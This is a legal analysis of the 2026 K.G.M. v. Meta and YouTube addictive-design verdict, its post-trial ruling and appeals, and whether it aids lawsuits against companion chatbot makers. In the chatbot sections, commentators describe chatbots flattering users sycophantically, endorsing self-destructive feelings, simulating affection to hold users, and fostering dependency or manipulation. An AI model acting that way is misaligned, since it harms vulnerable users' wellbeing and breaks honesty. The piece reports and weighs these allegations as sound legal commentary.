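# What the Meta and YouTube addictive design verdict means for lawsuits over AI companion chatbots

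## What did the Los Angeles jury decide?

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* is a personal injury lawsuit over the design of Instagram, which Meta owns, and YouTube, which Google owns. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of a danger to minors, and it awarded the plaintiff, then 20, $6 million. Court papers give only her initials, but her lawyers called her Kaley during the trial. The case was not about chatbots. But families have also sued the makers of companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants, and several commentators argue that the verdict helps them. How much it helps depends on exactly what the jury decided, which news reports have not always described accurately.

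The case was a bellwether trial, a test case that goes first so that both sides can judge what many similar cases are worth. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, roughly 1,600 such cases were pending in California at the time, in addition to more than 10,000 individual suits and some 800 school district claims nationwide. One judge, Carolyn B. Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, oversees the California cases under a state procedure for coordinating suits from several counties.

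### The legal terms

A defendant is negligent if it owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm as a result. This duty is centuries old, as the law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) points out, and it applies to software companies as it does to anyone else. Failure to warn is a narrower claim that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every precaution.

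A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for the harm. California juries can add punitive damages, which punish highly reprehensible conduct and deter similar acts (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026).

Online companies usually invoke two protections against such claims. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. It bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of that content (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of the government, including its courts, to penalize speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover a company that compiles and curates other people's speech.

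### Why the lawyers built the case on design

K.G.M. sued in July 2023. She blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters for compulsive use that began when she was six, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026). She alleged that this use caused anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

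How the features work matters to the legal argument. A feed with infinite scroll has no bottom, so the user never reaches a natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer choosing to continue. Beauty filters alter a face in a photo before the user posts it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook, told Scientific American that infinite scroll and autoplay were there to increase the time people spent, and that the company chose notifications based on how often they brought people back.

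Her lawyers targeted these features because Section 230 would probably have blocked a claim over individual posts or videos, which the company could say someone else had made. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the lawyers argued that the platforms were unsafe by design because they encouraged prolonged and compulsive use.

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to end the case before trial. She refused on November 5, 2025, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which contains the clearest statement of the theory that later went to the jury. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content, so any harm came from what others had posted. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself be a source of liability even when it works by keeping a user in front of harmful material. K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling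 itself harmed her, and Meta had not objected to that testimony. Kuhl also rejected the idea that Section 230 applies whenever the injury would not have happened without third-party content. Because a feed without posts would not harm anyone, that test would block lawsuits over almost any feature of a social network.

Kuhl treated Meta's First Amendment argument in much the same way. Meta said the claims attacked its choices about how to organize and present other people's speech. Kuhl thought endless scroll was not much like a publisher choosing what to put in a compilation, because the alleged harm came from how the feature made K.G.M. use the app, regardless of what the posts contained. That left a factual dispute over whether the design or the content hurt K.G.M., which a jury had to resolve.

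In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, Goldman (2026) calls this line between design and content "illusory." Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a longtime advocate of Section 230, argues that a social media service consists of third-party content, and that arranging the service is an editorial decision about how to present that content. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, disagrees. He told Scientific American that courts already separate a book's content from how it was printed, even if the boundary is unsettled, and that a social media app is closer to a slot machine that buzzes in your pocket and spins the next round by itself.

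Dickinson's account fits autoplay and infinite scroll well, because they work the same way on any content. It fits recommendation algorithms less well, because they choose which post comes next, which is much closer to what an editor does.

Kuhl's jury instructions drew roughly the same line. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the wording. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing third-party content on its platform or for recommending that content to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's "design or operation". So although K.G.M. had listed algorithmic recommendations among the features she blamed, jurors could not properly find for her on the ground that YouTube had suggested a bad video. Calvert, a critic of the verdict at the American Enterprise Institute, regards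 this approach as a way to dodge Section 230 and the First Amendment. It did avoid both, and whether it did so legitimately is now a question for the appeal courts.

### The evidence at trial

K.G.M. had also sued TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Both settled with her on confidential terms days before the trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* reported. Both remain defendants in thousands of other suits. Only Meta and YouTube went to trial, which lasted almost eight weeks.

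K.G.M. testified in late February that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long." Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial says she was on*, describe testimony that closely followed the list of features. Notifications gave her a "rush," and she would go to the bathroom during school to check them. She set up several accounts to like and comment on her own posts. Her attempts to limit her use failed. Her lawyers unrolled a canvas banner nearly 35 feet long, covered with photographs she had posted on Instagram, and she said almost all of them had a filter. She said she did not have the feelings connected with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters.

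She also said that cyberbullying on the platforms made her feel bad, but she kept scrolling because staying away made her feel worse. A juror who believed this had a reason to attribute her use to the apps' design rather than to enjoyment of their content.

The rest of her case concerned what the companies knew. Mark Lanier, her lead trial lawyer, showed jurors internal documents about engagement. One described an early YouTube "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). That target alone does not show that anyone at YouTube expected to hurt children. Lanier relied on other documents from both companies for that, which he told the jury in closing showed a clear understanding that the platforms could be addictive.

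The plaintiff called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as an adverse witness, and he testified for a day on February 18. He insisted that Meta does not design its platforms to maximize the time users spend on them, and disputed internal documents that suggested otherwise. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) quotes him as saying of the safety tools Meta had added in recent years, "I always wish we could have gotten there sooner." Two jurors, including the foreperson, told reporters afterwards that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also testified.

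The defense mostly disputed what had caused K.G.M.'s problems. Meta's lawyers argued that she had serious troubles before she ever used social media: her father left when she was three, her mother, they said, abused her verbally and physically, and she was bullied at school. They argued that she used social media to cope. K.G.M. confirmed under cross-examination that no doctor or therapist had ever diagnosed her with a social media addiction. She said she had never raised it with them because she feared they would tell her to get off the platforms. Nearly 20 times during the cross-examination, Meta's lawyer pointed her to a 2025 deposition that contradicted her answers. Many of these answers were about whether a family event had affected her mental health. In court she tended to say that it had not, or not by much, but in the deposition she had often said the opposite.

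Each side could use evidence from her former therapist, Victoria Burke. Burke testified that K.G.M.'s social media and her sense of self "were closely related" and that events online could make or break her mood. But Burke wrote little about social media in her notes from about six months of sessions in 2019, and one thing she did write was that K.G.M. felt she had a place to be seen there.

YouTube's lawyers argued instead that it is a video service, closer to television than to a social network, and that its features are not addictive. They pointed out that K.G.M.'s medical records did not mention an addiction to YouTube. According to the company's data, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short vertical videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature appeared in 2020. That figure weakens a claim about infinite scroll on YouTube, but it does not measure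 her use of autoplay on ordinary videos, which she had separately blamed.

Under California's usual test, she had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. She did not have to show that the platforms were the only cause of her condition. Lanier illustrated the point in closing with a cupcake, which contains very little baking soda but would not rise without it. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*, also report that Kuhl told jurors to treat the claim against each company as a separate lawsuit.

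### The questions and the answers

Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They had a separate form for each company, with the same seven questions on both. Reduced to plain words, the questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were these:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
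3. Was Meta aware, or should it reasonably have been aware, that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, in the hands of a minor using it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have warned of the danger or given instructions for safe use?
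7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and yes to all seven again on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The vote was 10-2, and a civil verdict in California needs only nine of the 12 jurors. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the same two jurors dissented throughout on whether the companies should be liable.

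The first two questions concern the negligence claim, and the other five concern the failure-to-warn claim. The jury was not asked whether Instagram or YouTube was a defective product, and it did not find that either was. Kuhl had ruled in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that the platforms are not products for the purposes of strict liability, and by the time of trial only negligence and negligent failure to warn remained. Some accounts blur the distinction between negligence and product defect. The Daily Journal refers to a novel "product defect" theory, and according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), the jury found that each company had "knowingly designed dangerous products." The distinction matters because a plaintiff who relies on this verdict can claim support only for a judgment about how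 people at a company behaved, not for a finding that the product itself was defective.

These seven answers don't support "knowingly" either, because a juror could answer yes to the third question by deciding that a company should have known its designs were dangerous. The ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) also went further than the answers by reporting a finding that both companies knew.

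The jury also did not say which feature caused the harm. The questions it answered concern the "design or operation" of each platform as a whole, and none of them uses the word "addiction". One juror may therefore have based a vote on the notifications and another on the filters. Before trial, Meta had asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl refused because California procedure does not let a judge decide part of a claim in that way.

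### The money

The jury put K.G.M.'s compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. This vote was closer, at 9-3, the narrowest margin allowed. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* listed only Meta and YouTube and required their shares to add up to 100%. Jurors could not assign a share to her family, her school, TikTok or Snap. The 70% therefore compares Meta's responsibility with YouTube's and does not estimate how much of K.G.M.'s suffering came from Instagram.

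On the same form, jurors found that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud." K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the rest of her case required. Any one of the three was enough, so Crowell & Moring is not quite right to say that the jury found the companies malicious, fraudulent and oppressive.

That answer led to a short second phase on punitive damages the same afternoon. Kuhl read out agreed figures for stockholder equity, about $217 billion for Meta and about $415 billion for Google's parent. Lanier argued that the companies had knowingly targeted children and that only a financial penalty would deter them. Google's lawyer, Luis Li, listed parental controls, YouTube Kids and limits on notifications, some more than a decade old, and conceded that they were not perfect. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, asked whether the company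 was "on the right path" and reminded jurors that the case concerned one plaintiff.

After about 40 minutes the jury awarded another $3 million, $2.1 million of it against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In all, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Measured against the figures Kuhl had just read out, this is almost nothing: Meta's punitive share comes to about a thousandth of one percent of its equity. The two jurors who spoke to reporters said the panel had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn, and by considering what Kaley had been through and the kind of job she could now hold. That is a natural way to work out compensation. It is an odd way to set a punishment for two of the largest companies in the world, and it suggests that the sum is a weak guide to what another jury would award. (A day earlier, in a separate case under state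 consumer law, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million.)

### Judge Kuhl's ruling of June 9, 2026

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial or, failing that, for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which the judge overrides the jury's decision. At a hearing in early June, YouTube's lawyers said that K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech" by challenging likes, notifications and curated feeds. They also said that punitive damages had no basis because no evidence showed that YouTube believed it was harming young people and carried on regardless. Meta again relied on Section 230, arguing, according to a summary by Hollingsworth LLP, that any addiction came from K.G.M.'s interaction with messages, likes and photographs that other people had supplied, and that the features merely helped to publish them.

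Kuhl denied the motions on June 9 in a 26-page ruling. She found "substantial evidence" that Meta's features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including social media addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." She also found substantial evidence that YouTube's features would maximize engagement "to the point of creating addiction," whatever the particular content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. In her view, Section 230 did not protect the companies because it does not address their design choices. She also noted, as Insurance Journal reported, that jurors had heard repeated instructions not to consider content.

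A press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes Kuhl's ruling on warnings and punishment. Kuhl wrote that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms to minors from the design features. The companies had long argued that a warning would have changed nothing, since K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl had answered that argument before trial. K.G.M.'s expert wanted large, prominent warnings, not a line buried in the terms. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she learned of the dangers only from a television program and would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier, so a warning could have worked on the parent even if it would not have worked on the child.

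On punitive damages, Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users," and evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of minors' safety. Lawyers with a stake in the case chose these quotations, but MLex's independent summary, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), also reports that she found ample evidence for the punitive award.

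Kuhl repeatedly refers to "substantial evidence" in her ruling, which means only that the jury had enough evidence to decide as it did. Another jury with the same evidence might have sided with the two dissenters, and Kuhl did not say otherwise. Her answers on Section 230 and the First Amendment, by contrast, concern questions of law, which a higher court can decide afresh. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

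## Why do commentators say the verdict opens the way for chatbot suits?

Two days after the verdict, the American political magazine The Nation published *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (Futrelle, 2026). Futrelle gives little weight to the $6 million, since Meta made roughly $165 million a day in profit in 2025. He cares more that a jury has treated psychological harm from addictive design as a personal injury that someone can sue over, which he calls a "legal proof of concept." If that survives appeal, he writes, it will help the thousands of people already suing social media companies. He expects many later cases to concern companion chatbots, whose harms, he writes, "can be even more severe and insidious."

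Futrelle's main reason is that young people can become attached to chatbots, which can imitate love, while Instagram only competes for their attention. He thinks few things affect young people more strongly than the feeling of love. He also finds it unsurprising that chatbots endorse whatever a user feels, however self-destructive, because companies train them to give answers that human testers find pleasing. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter sycophancy.

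### The argument step by step

Futrelle writes as a journalist and does not number his premises. In order, they come to this:

1. Psychological harm from addictive design is an injury for which a court can award damages.
2. Companies design companion chatbots to hold users through simulated affection.
3. Those companies knew the risks.
4. Therefore the legal theory that worked against Meta and YouTube also works against them.

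Judge Kuhl answered the legal question of whether a person can recover damages for this kind of harm when she let the claims go to trial. The K.G.M. jury only applied her instructions to one woman's evidence. Some legal scholars worry about how far this liability could extend. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Omri Ben-Shahar on lawsuits against social media giants*, law professor Ben-Shahar says that the new element is addiction, which he finds "very abstract", and that it could create very broad liability. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar whom Calvert quotes, objects that video games, television series and novels with cliffhangers all aim to keep people coming back. A plaintiff who sues a chatbot maker therefore has to name something more specific than a product people find hard to put down. Simulated affection is a better candidate than most, because a novelist cannot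 reply to each reader as a lover would.

Plaintiffs have to prove what each company designed and what it knew, using internal documents and testimony, as K.G.M.'s lawyers did. Futrelle concludes that the companies understood the risks and chose engagement anyway, based on academic studies and press reports about Meta's internal rules for chatbots and a hurried release at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The hurried release is weak evidence that OpenAI understood the risks, because a company that tests too briefly may never find out what its product does to people. But a failure-to-warn claim also covers a maker that *should* have known, so a plaintiff can win damages by proving less than Futrelle asserts.

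Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), which applies the Meta verdicts to an insurer's suit against OpenAI, offers another way to support the claim about knowledge. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that developers have almost no insight into why their models produce any particular output. If that is right, a developer can hardly defend itself by calling a failure unpredictable. This argument may help show general carelessness, but it does little to show that anyone at the company expected users to become attached to its chatbot.

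The conclusion is again a legal claim, and the three premises alone do not establish it. K.G.M. also had to prove that the design harmed her personally, as every chatbot plaintiff will. A court would also have to accept that the two kinds of design are alike in the ways that matter. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, which helped Kuhl separate it from content, but a chatbot expresses affection in words, so its design may be harder to separate from what it says. Futrelle does not discuss this difference, which is the weakest point in his case.

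### Dupré's version

Dupré (2026) had made a similar argument a day earlier in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, on the technology news site Futurism, but she compares the lawsuits more than the products. The suits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, a platform where users talk with fictional characters, involve very different people and outcomes. According to Dupré, they share a central allegation that the companies acted recklessly, rushed unsafe products to market, and chose features that kept people engaged despite the harm to them. Her main example of such a feature is the chatbots' humanlike manner. Social media plaintiffs had just won with the same kind of allegation.

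For Futrelle, the verdict's importance depends on the appeal. Dupré mentions the appeals but points out that plaintiffs are already testing the same argument against AI companies. She is right, so "opens the way" is a slight exaggeration. A federal judge let most claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead in May 2025, ten months before the K.G.M. verdict, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Families could already sue, and the verdict gave them an example of a jury accepting a design claim.

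Dupré also writes that jurors found the platforms to be "defective products," but they made no such finding. The error matters for chatbots because some of the suits against OpenAI include claims of strict product liability, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Kuhl had kept that theory from the K.G.M. jury.

She points out that a chatbot's words come from the company's own system, whereas the posts on Instagram come mostly from users. Derrick Cogburn, a professor who co-directs an internet governance lab, thinks this makes the case against chatbot makers "even stronger." In American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean for the Future* (2026), he says that these companies have no "third-party content to hide behind." Someone suing a chatbot company may therefore not need to build the case around design, as K.G.M.'s lawyers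 did.

Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, argues that AI companies have less basis for invoking either Section 230 or the First Amendment because chatbots generate text from probability models instead of posting or curating what people say. She overstates the First Amendment point when she writes that the only court to consider the question said that chatbot outputs are not speech. Calvert quotes the judge, Anne Conway, as writing at an early stage of the case that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech," which leaves the question open. Batt is more careful about causation, writing that AI companies can still blame other events in a plaintiff's life and that K.G.M.'s win suggests only that this defense may not always succeed with a jury.

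### Lawyers with a stake in the answer

Batt works for Tech Justice Law, also known as the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal nonprofit that has brought several of the chatbot suits. On the day of the verdict, the group published a statement, *The Jury Has Spoken*, calling for companies to answer for the foreseeable results of intentional design, "whether those companies are social media platforms or building generative AI products." Meetali Jain, its director, added that this holds "regardless of the specific tech product." Her version of the argument is the broadest of all, because it makes the type of product irrelevant. That is reasonable as a moral position, but in court the type of product may decide which defenses a company has.

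Matthew Bergman, whose firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represents K.G.M. and is also suing OpenAI, draws a sharper distinction between the products. He told Stephanie Hepburn for *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case* that social media companies run an "attention economy" because they sell advertisers access to the time children spend on their apps. Chatbot companies, he said, run an "intimacy economy." The closer a user feels to the chatbot, the more the company learns about what makes that person buy things, and the more chances it has to manipulate them. Bergman calls this "much more pernicious." He thinks a chatbot that only provides information is unlikely to cause severe mental harm.

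If Bergman is right, chatbots may be more dangerous than social media feeds, but the differences between the two also make a verdict about scrolling and autoplay harder to apply to chatbots.

Tech Justice Law and Bergman's firm jointly filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. A generous reading of the K.G.M. verdict helps them in settlement talks whether or not a court would accept it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reading is correct.

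Lawyers and academics outside those suits have also seen a connection. Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, predicted an "era of products liability" in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero proposes applying products liability to companion chatbots because, she argues, companies design them to maximize profit and collect training data. She says that users often face manipulation, growing dependence and even addiction, and that the most vulnerable suffer most.

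The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner is more cautious in *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. It calls the social media cases "not a perfect template" for suits against AI companies but "an important preview." It expects failure to warn to matter more for AI than it has for social media, because plaintiffs can name specific dangers that a company might have disclosed, such as emotional dependency or the reinforcement of delusions. Futrelle leaves out failure to warn, although it was one of the two claims that K.G.M. won.

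Lawyers have also applied the design theory to other products, as *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (Bond, 2026) describes. In 2017 Carrie Goldberg sued the dating app Grindr as a defective product, on behalf of a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. She lost because of Section 230. Four years later an appeals court let a suit go ahead over a Snapchat speed filter involved in fatal car crashes. The day after the K.G.M. verdict, a plaintiff in Massachusetts accused the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel of fostering gambling addiction. The credit rating agency Moody's counts more than 4,000 pending cases against 166 companies over addictive software design.

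### The tobacco comparison

Dupré notes that some observers called the verdict Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment." Futrelle says the tobacco suits showed that cigarette makers understood the danger, made smoking addictive anyway, and hid what they knew. He thinks the evidence against AI companies is even more explicit.

Proving all this about tobacco took about half a century. Smokers began suing in the 1950s, and for about forty years the companies won almost every case, often by arguing that people had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s, internal documents revealed what executives had known about nicotine, and state governments sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The largest companies settled with 46 states in 1998 for about $200 billion. Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* calls this a "judgment," but a settlement doesn't establish what the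 companies knew. A much firmer finding came in 2006, when federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

In the Psychiatric Times article, the psychiatrist Allen Frances says the settlement and the regulation that came with it greatly weakened the tobacco industry, and that adult smoking in the United States fell from 43% to 12%. Lawsuits cannot explain all of that fall, because the 43% figure dates from the mid-1960s and the rate was already down to about 24% by 1998, the year of the settlement. Sarah Gardner, who leads the child safety group Heat Initiative, gave Bond a more plausible explanation of what changed the industry: "it wasn't one thing, it was everything together."

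Futrelle's evidence about AI companies is also weaker than the tobacco evidence in one respect. The tobacco documents were so damaging because they showed that companies had measured a harm and then hidden the result. Permissive rules and rushed testing may show poor priorities, but they don't show that kind of concealment. Evidence of it may still emerge as the chatbot suits proceed.

Critics of the verdict reject the comparison with tobacco altogether. Calvert (2026) argues in *A Landmark Tech Ruling and What Lies Ahead* that suing cigarette makers raised no First Amendment problem because cigarettes convey no expression, and that social media gives young people friendships and information. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, writes in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that cigarettes cause cancer whatever else is happening in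 a smoker's life, whereas the relationship between social media and mental health varies from person to person and depends on dozens of other factors. Dov Grunschlag, the lawyer whom Frances interviews, accepts one difference, which is that tobacco and opioids are addictive by nature, while plaintiffs say that social media is addictive by design. That difference can help a plaintiff, because a company can change a design.

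### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics also think the verdict settles far less than its supporters suppose. Goldman calls it "just one datapoint." Lawyers on both sides will refine their presentations, and later plaintiffs will have different histories. "One scenario is that these trials get entirely vaporized" on appeal, he said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*. Masnick asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same scroll and notifications, but with only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, so he concludes that the features do nothing without the content. A companion chatbot's appeal probably also depends on its content, but the company's own system writes the words, so the company cannot say that its users wrote them. It can still say that the words are protected speech, and Calvert thinks that question may be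 the "ultimate issue" in the chatbot cases. If courts agree that the words are protected, he argues, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

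## How much does the verdict bind other courts?

The K.G.M. verdict does not bind any other court. In law, a precedent is a court's ruling on a question of law that later courts must follow, and jurors make no such rulings. They take the law from the judge, decide what happened to one plaintiff, and give no reasons that another court could apply. Some commentators call the verdict a precedent, which is fair in everyday speech because K.G.M. was the first of these plaintiffs to win. *The platform is the product*, an essay on SCOCAblog, a site about the California Supreme Court, credits it with setting "a significant precedent" for thousands of pending suits.

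In theory the verdict could still bind the two companies that lost. Under issue preclusion, a court can stop a party that has fully argued a question and lost from arguing it again against a new opponent. But a California judgment has no such effect while an appeal is pending. The jury also never said which feature caused the harm, so a later plaintiff would struggle to identify a question the jury had settled. OpenAI and Character.AI took no part in the trial, so preclusion cannot apply to them. Google has been a defendant in both social media and chatbot suits, but a finding about how it ran YouTube does not settle any question about a chatbot.

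### Trial judges and appeal courts

Judge Kuhl ruled on questions of law, including Section 230, but because she is a trial judge, no other judge has to follow those rulings, even in the same courthouse. They matter a great deal within the coordinated proceeding she oversees. Elsewhere, lawyers can offer her reasoning only as an argument for the judge to consider.

Other judges have already disagreed with Judge Kuhl. On June 7, 2024, she ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court against four school districts that had sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over the cost of a mental health crisis among students. That October, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees the parallel national litigation, generally refused to dismiss other districts' negligence claims against the same companies. Claims Journal (2024) reported that more than 150 cases could go ahead before Gonzalez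 Rogers, while the companies looked set to escape more than 600 in Los Angeles. The districts in the federal litigation relied on the laws of nineteen states, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*. Those states included California, Florida and Rhode Island, where three of the four districts that lost before Kuhl are located.

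A published opinion from the California Court of Appeal would have much more force. Every trial judge in the state, including any hearing a suit against a chatbot maker, would have to follow it unless another published opinion conflicted with it or the California Supreme Court intervened. Lawyers in California generally may not cite an unpublished opinion as authority.

The effect would be weaker outside California. Judges in Texas or Florida could find the opinion persuasive, but they apply their own states' negligence law. Federal judges applying California negligence law would normally follow the opinion on that law. They would not have to accept its reading of Section 230 or the First Amendment, because those are federal questions, and only the US Supreme Court can settle them for every court in the country.

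### The appeals

Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, 2026, and YouTube filed its own on July 13. These notices only start the appeals. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings, and YouTube's lawyers were expected to do the same.

The likely issues are Section 230, the First Amendment and punitive damages, all of which the companies raised after the trial. Meta told Kuhl that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

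These arguments would affect chatbot suits very differently. If the appeal court accepts Meta's view of Section 230, most of the Los Angeles cases could collapse, but a chatbot maker would gain less because its own system writes the words that users read. A ruling that the First Amendment protects design choices would help a chatbot maker more. If the court avoids both questions, for example by ordering a new trial over a mistake in the jury instructions or by striking only the punitive damages, judges in chatbot cases would get very little guidance from the ruling.

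An answer will probably take a long time. In California, the opening brief is due 40 days after the trial record reaches the appeal court, and the other side then has 30 days to respond. Extensions are routine. After oral argument, the judges normally have 90 days to decide. Civil appeals there often take a year and a half or more, so a decision before the end of 2027 would be fairly quick. Either side could then ask the California Supreme Court to take the case.

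Meta also sought an answer from the federal courts. Before any trial, it appealed Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss claims under Section 230. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled that it had no jurisdiction. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, this was because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. A company can therefore wait to raise the defense on appeal until the case ends. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that about 2,400 suits could continue, but the judges did not say whether Section 230 bars them.

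The Ninth Circuit's decision to let the social media addiction lawsuits proceed mainly affects the timing of appeals. Federal trial judges in the circuit must follow it, so a chatbot maker that loses an early Section 230 argument in their courts will normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* suggested that the decision could lead to a flood of lawsuits. That overstates its effect, since the plaintiffs had already filed these suits and Gonzalez Rogers had already let much of the litigation continue.

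Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). EPIC, a digital rights group that supported the plaintiffs, says the Court has turned down every recent Section 230 petition. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) describes another petition, in which Meta asked the justices to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue addictive design claims. Meta argues that both Section 230 and the First Amendment bar such suits. If the justices take that case and reach those arguments, their ruling could matter far more to chatbot makers than anything a California court decides about K.G.M.

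### What happened in the next cases

The second bellwether plaintiff in Los Angeles was a Florida minor identified in court papers as R.K.C. He reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, but Meta refused to settle. On July 22, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta without receiving any money from it.

Meta had said that he opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts only about six months before suing, and that he averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Jessica Nall, a technology litigator at the law firm Withers, said light use does not automatically defeat a claim but makes it harder to blame infinite scroll or another design feature. The plaintiff may then have to argue that a few minutes of especially harmful content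 did the damage, which raises Section 230. K.G.M., who described being on social media all day, did not have this problem.

Goldman found it "shocking" that R.K.C. got no money from Meta, because the company must have been willing to pay for a trial by itself when a small payment might have avoided one. He did not think the outcome was much of a guide to the other cases, and he gives little weight to any of the bellwether results until the appeals courts rule.

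Jury selection for the next trial began on October 28, with Meta and Snap as defendants. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., who was 16. Two days later Meta settled with K.D.B. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that the lawyers announced the deal to Kuhl without disclosing its terms. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with both plaintiffs on November 2, ending the trial before it had properly begun.

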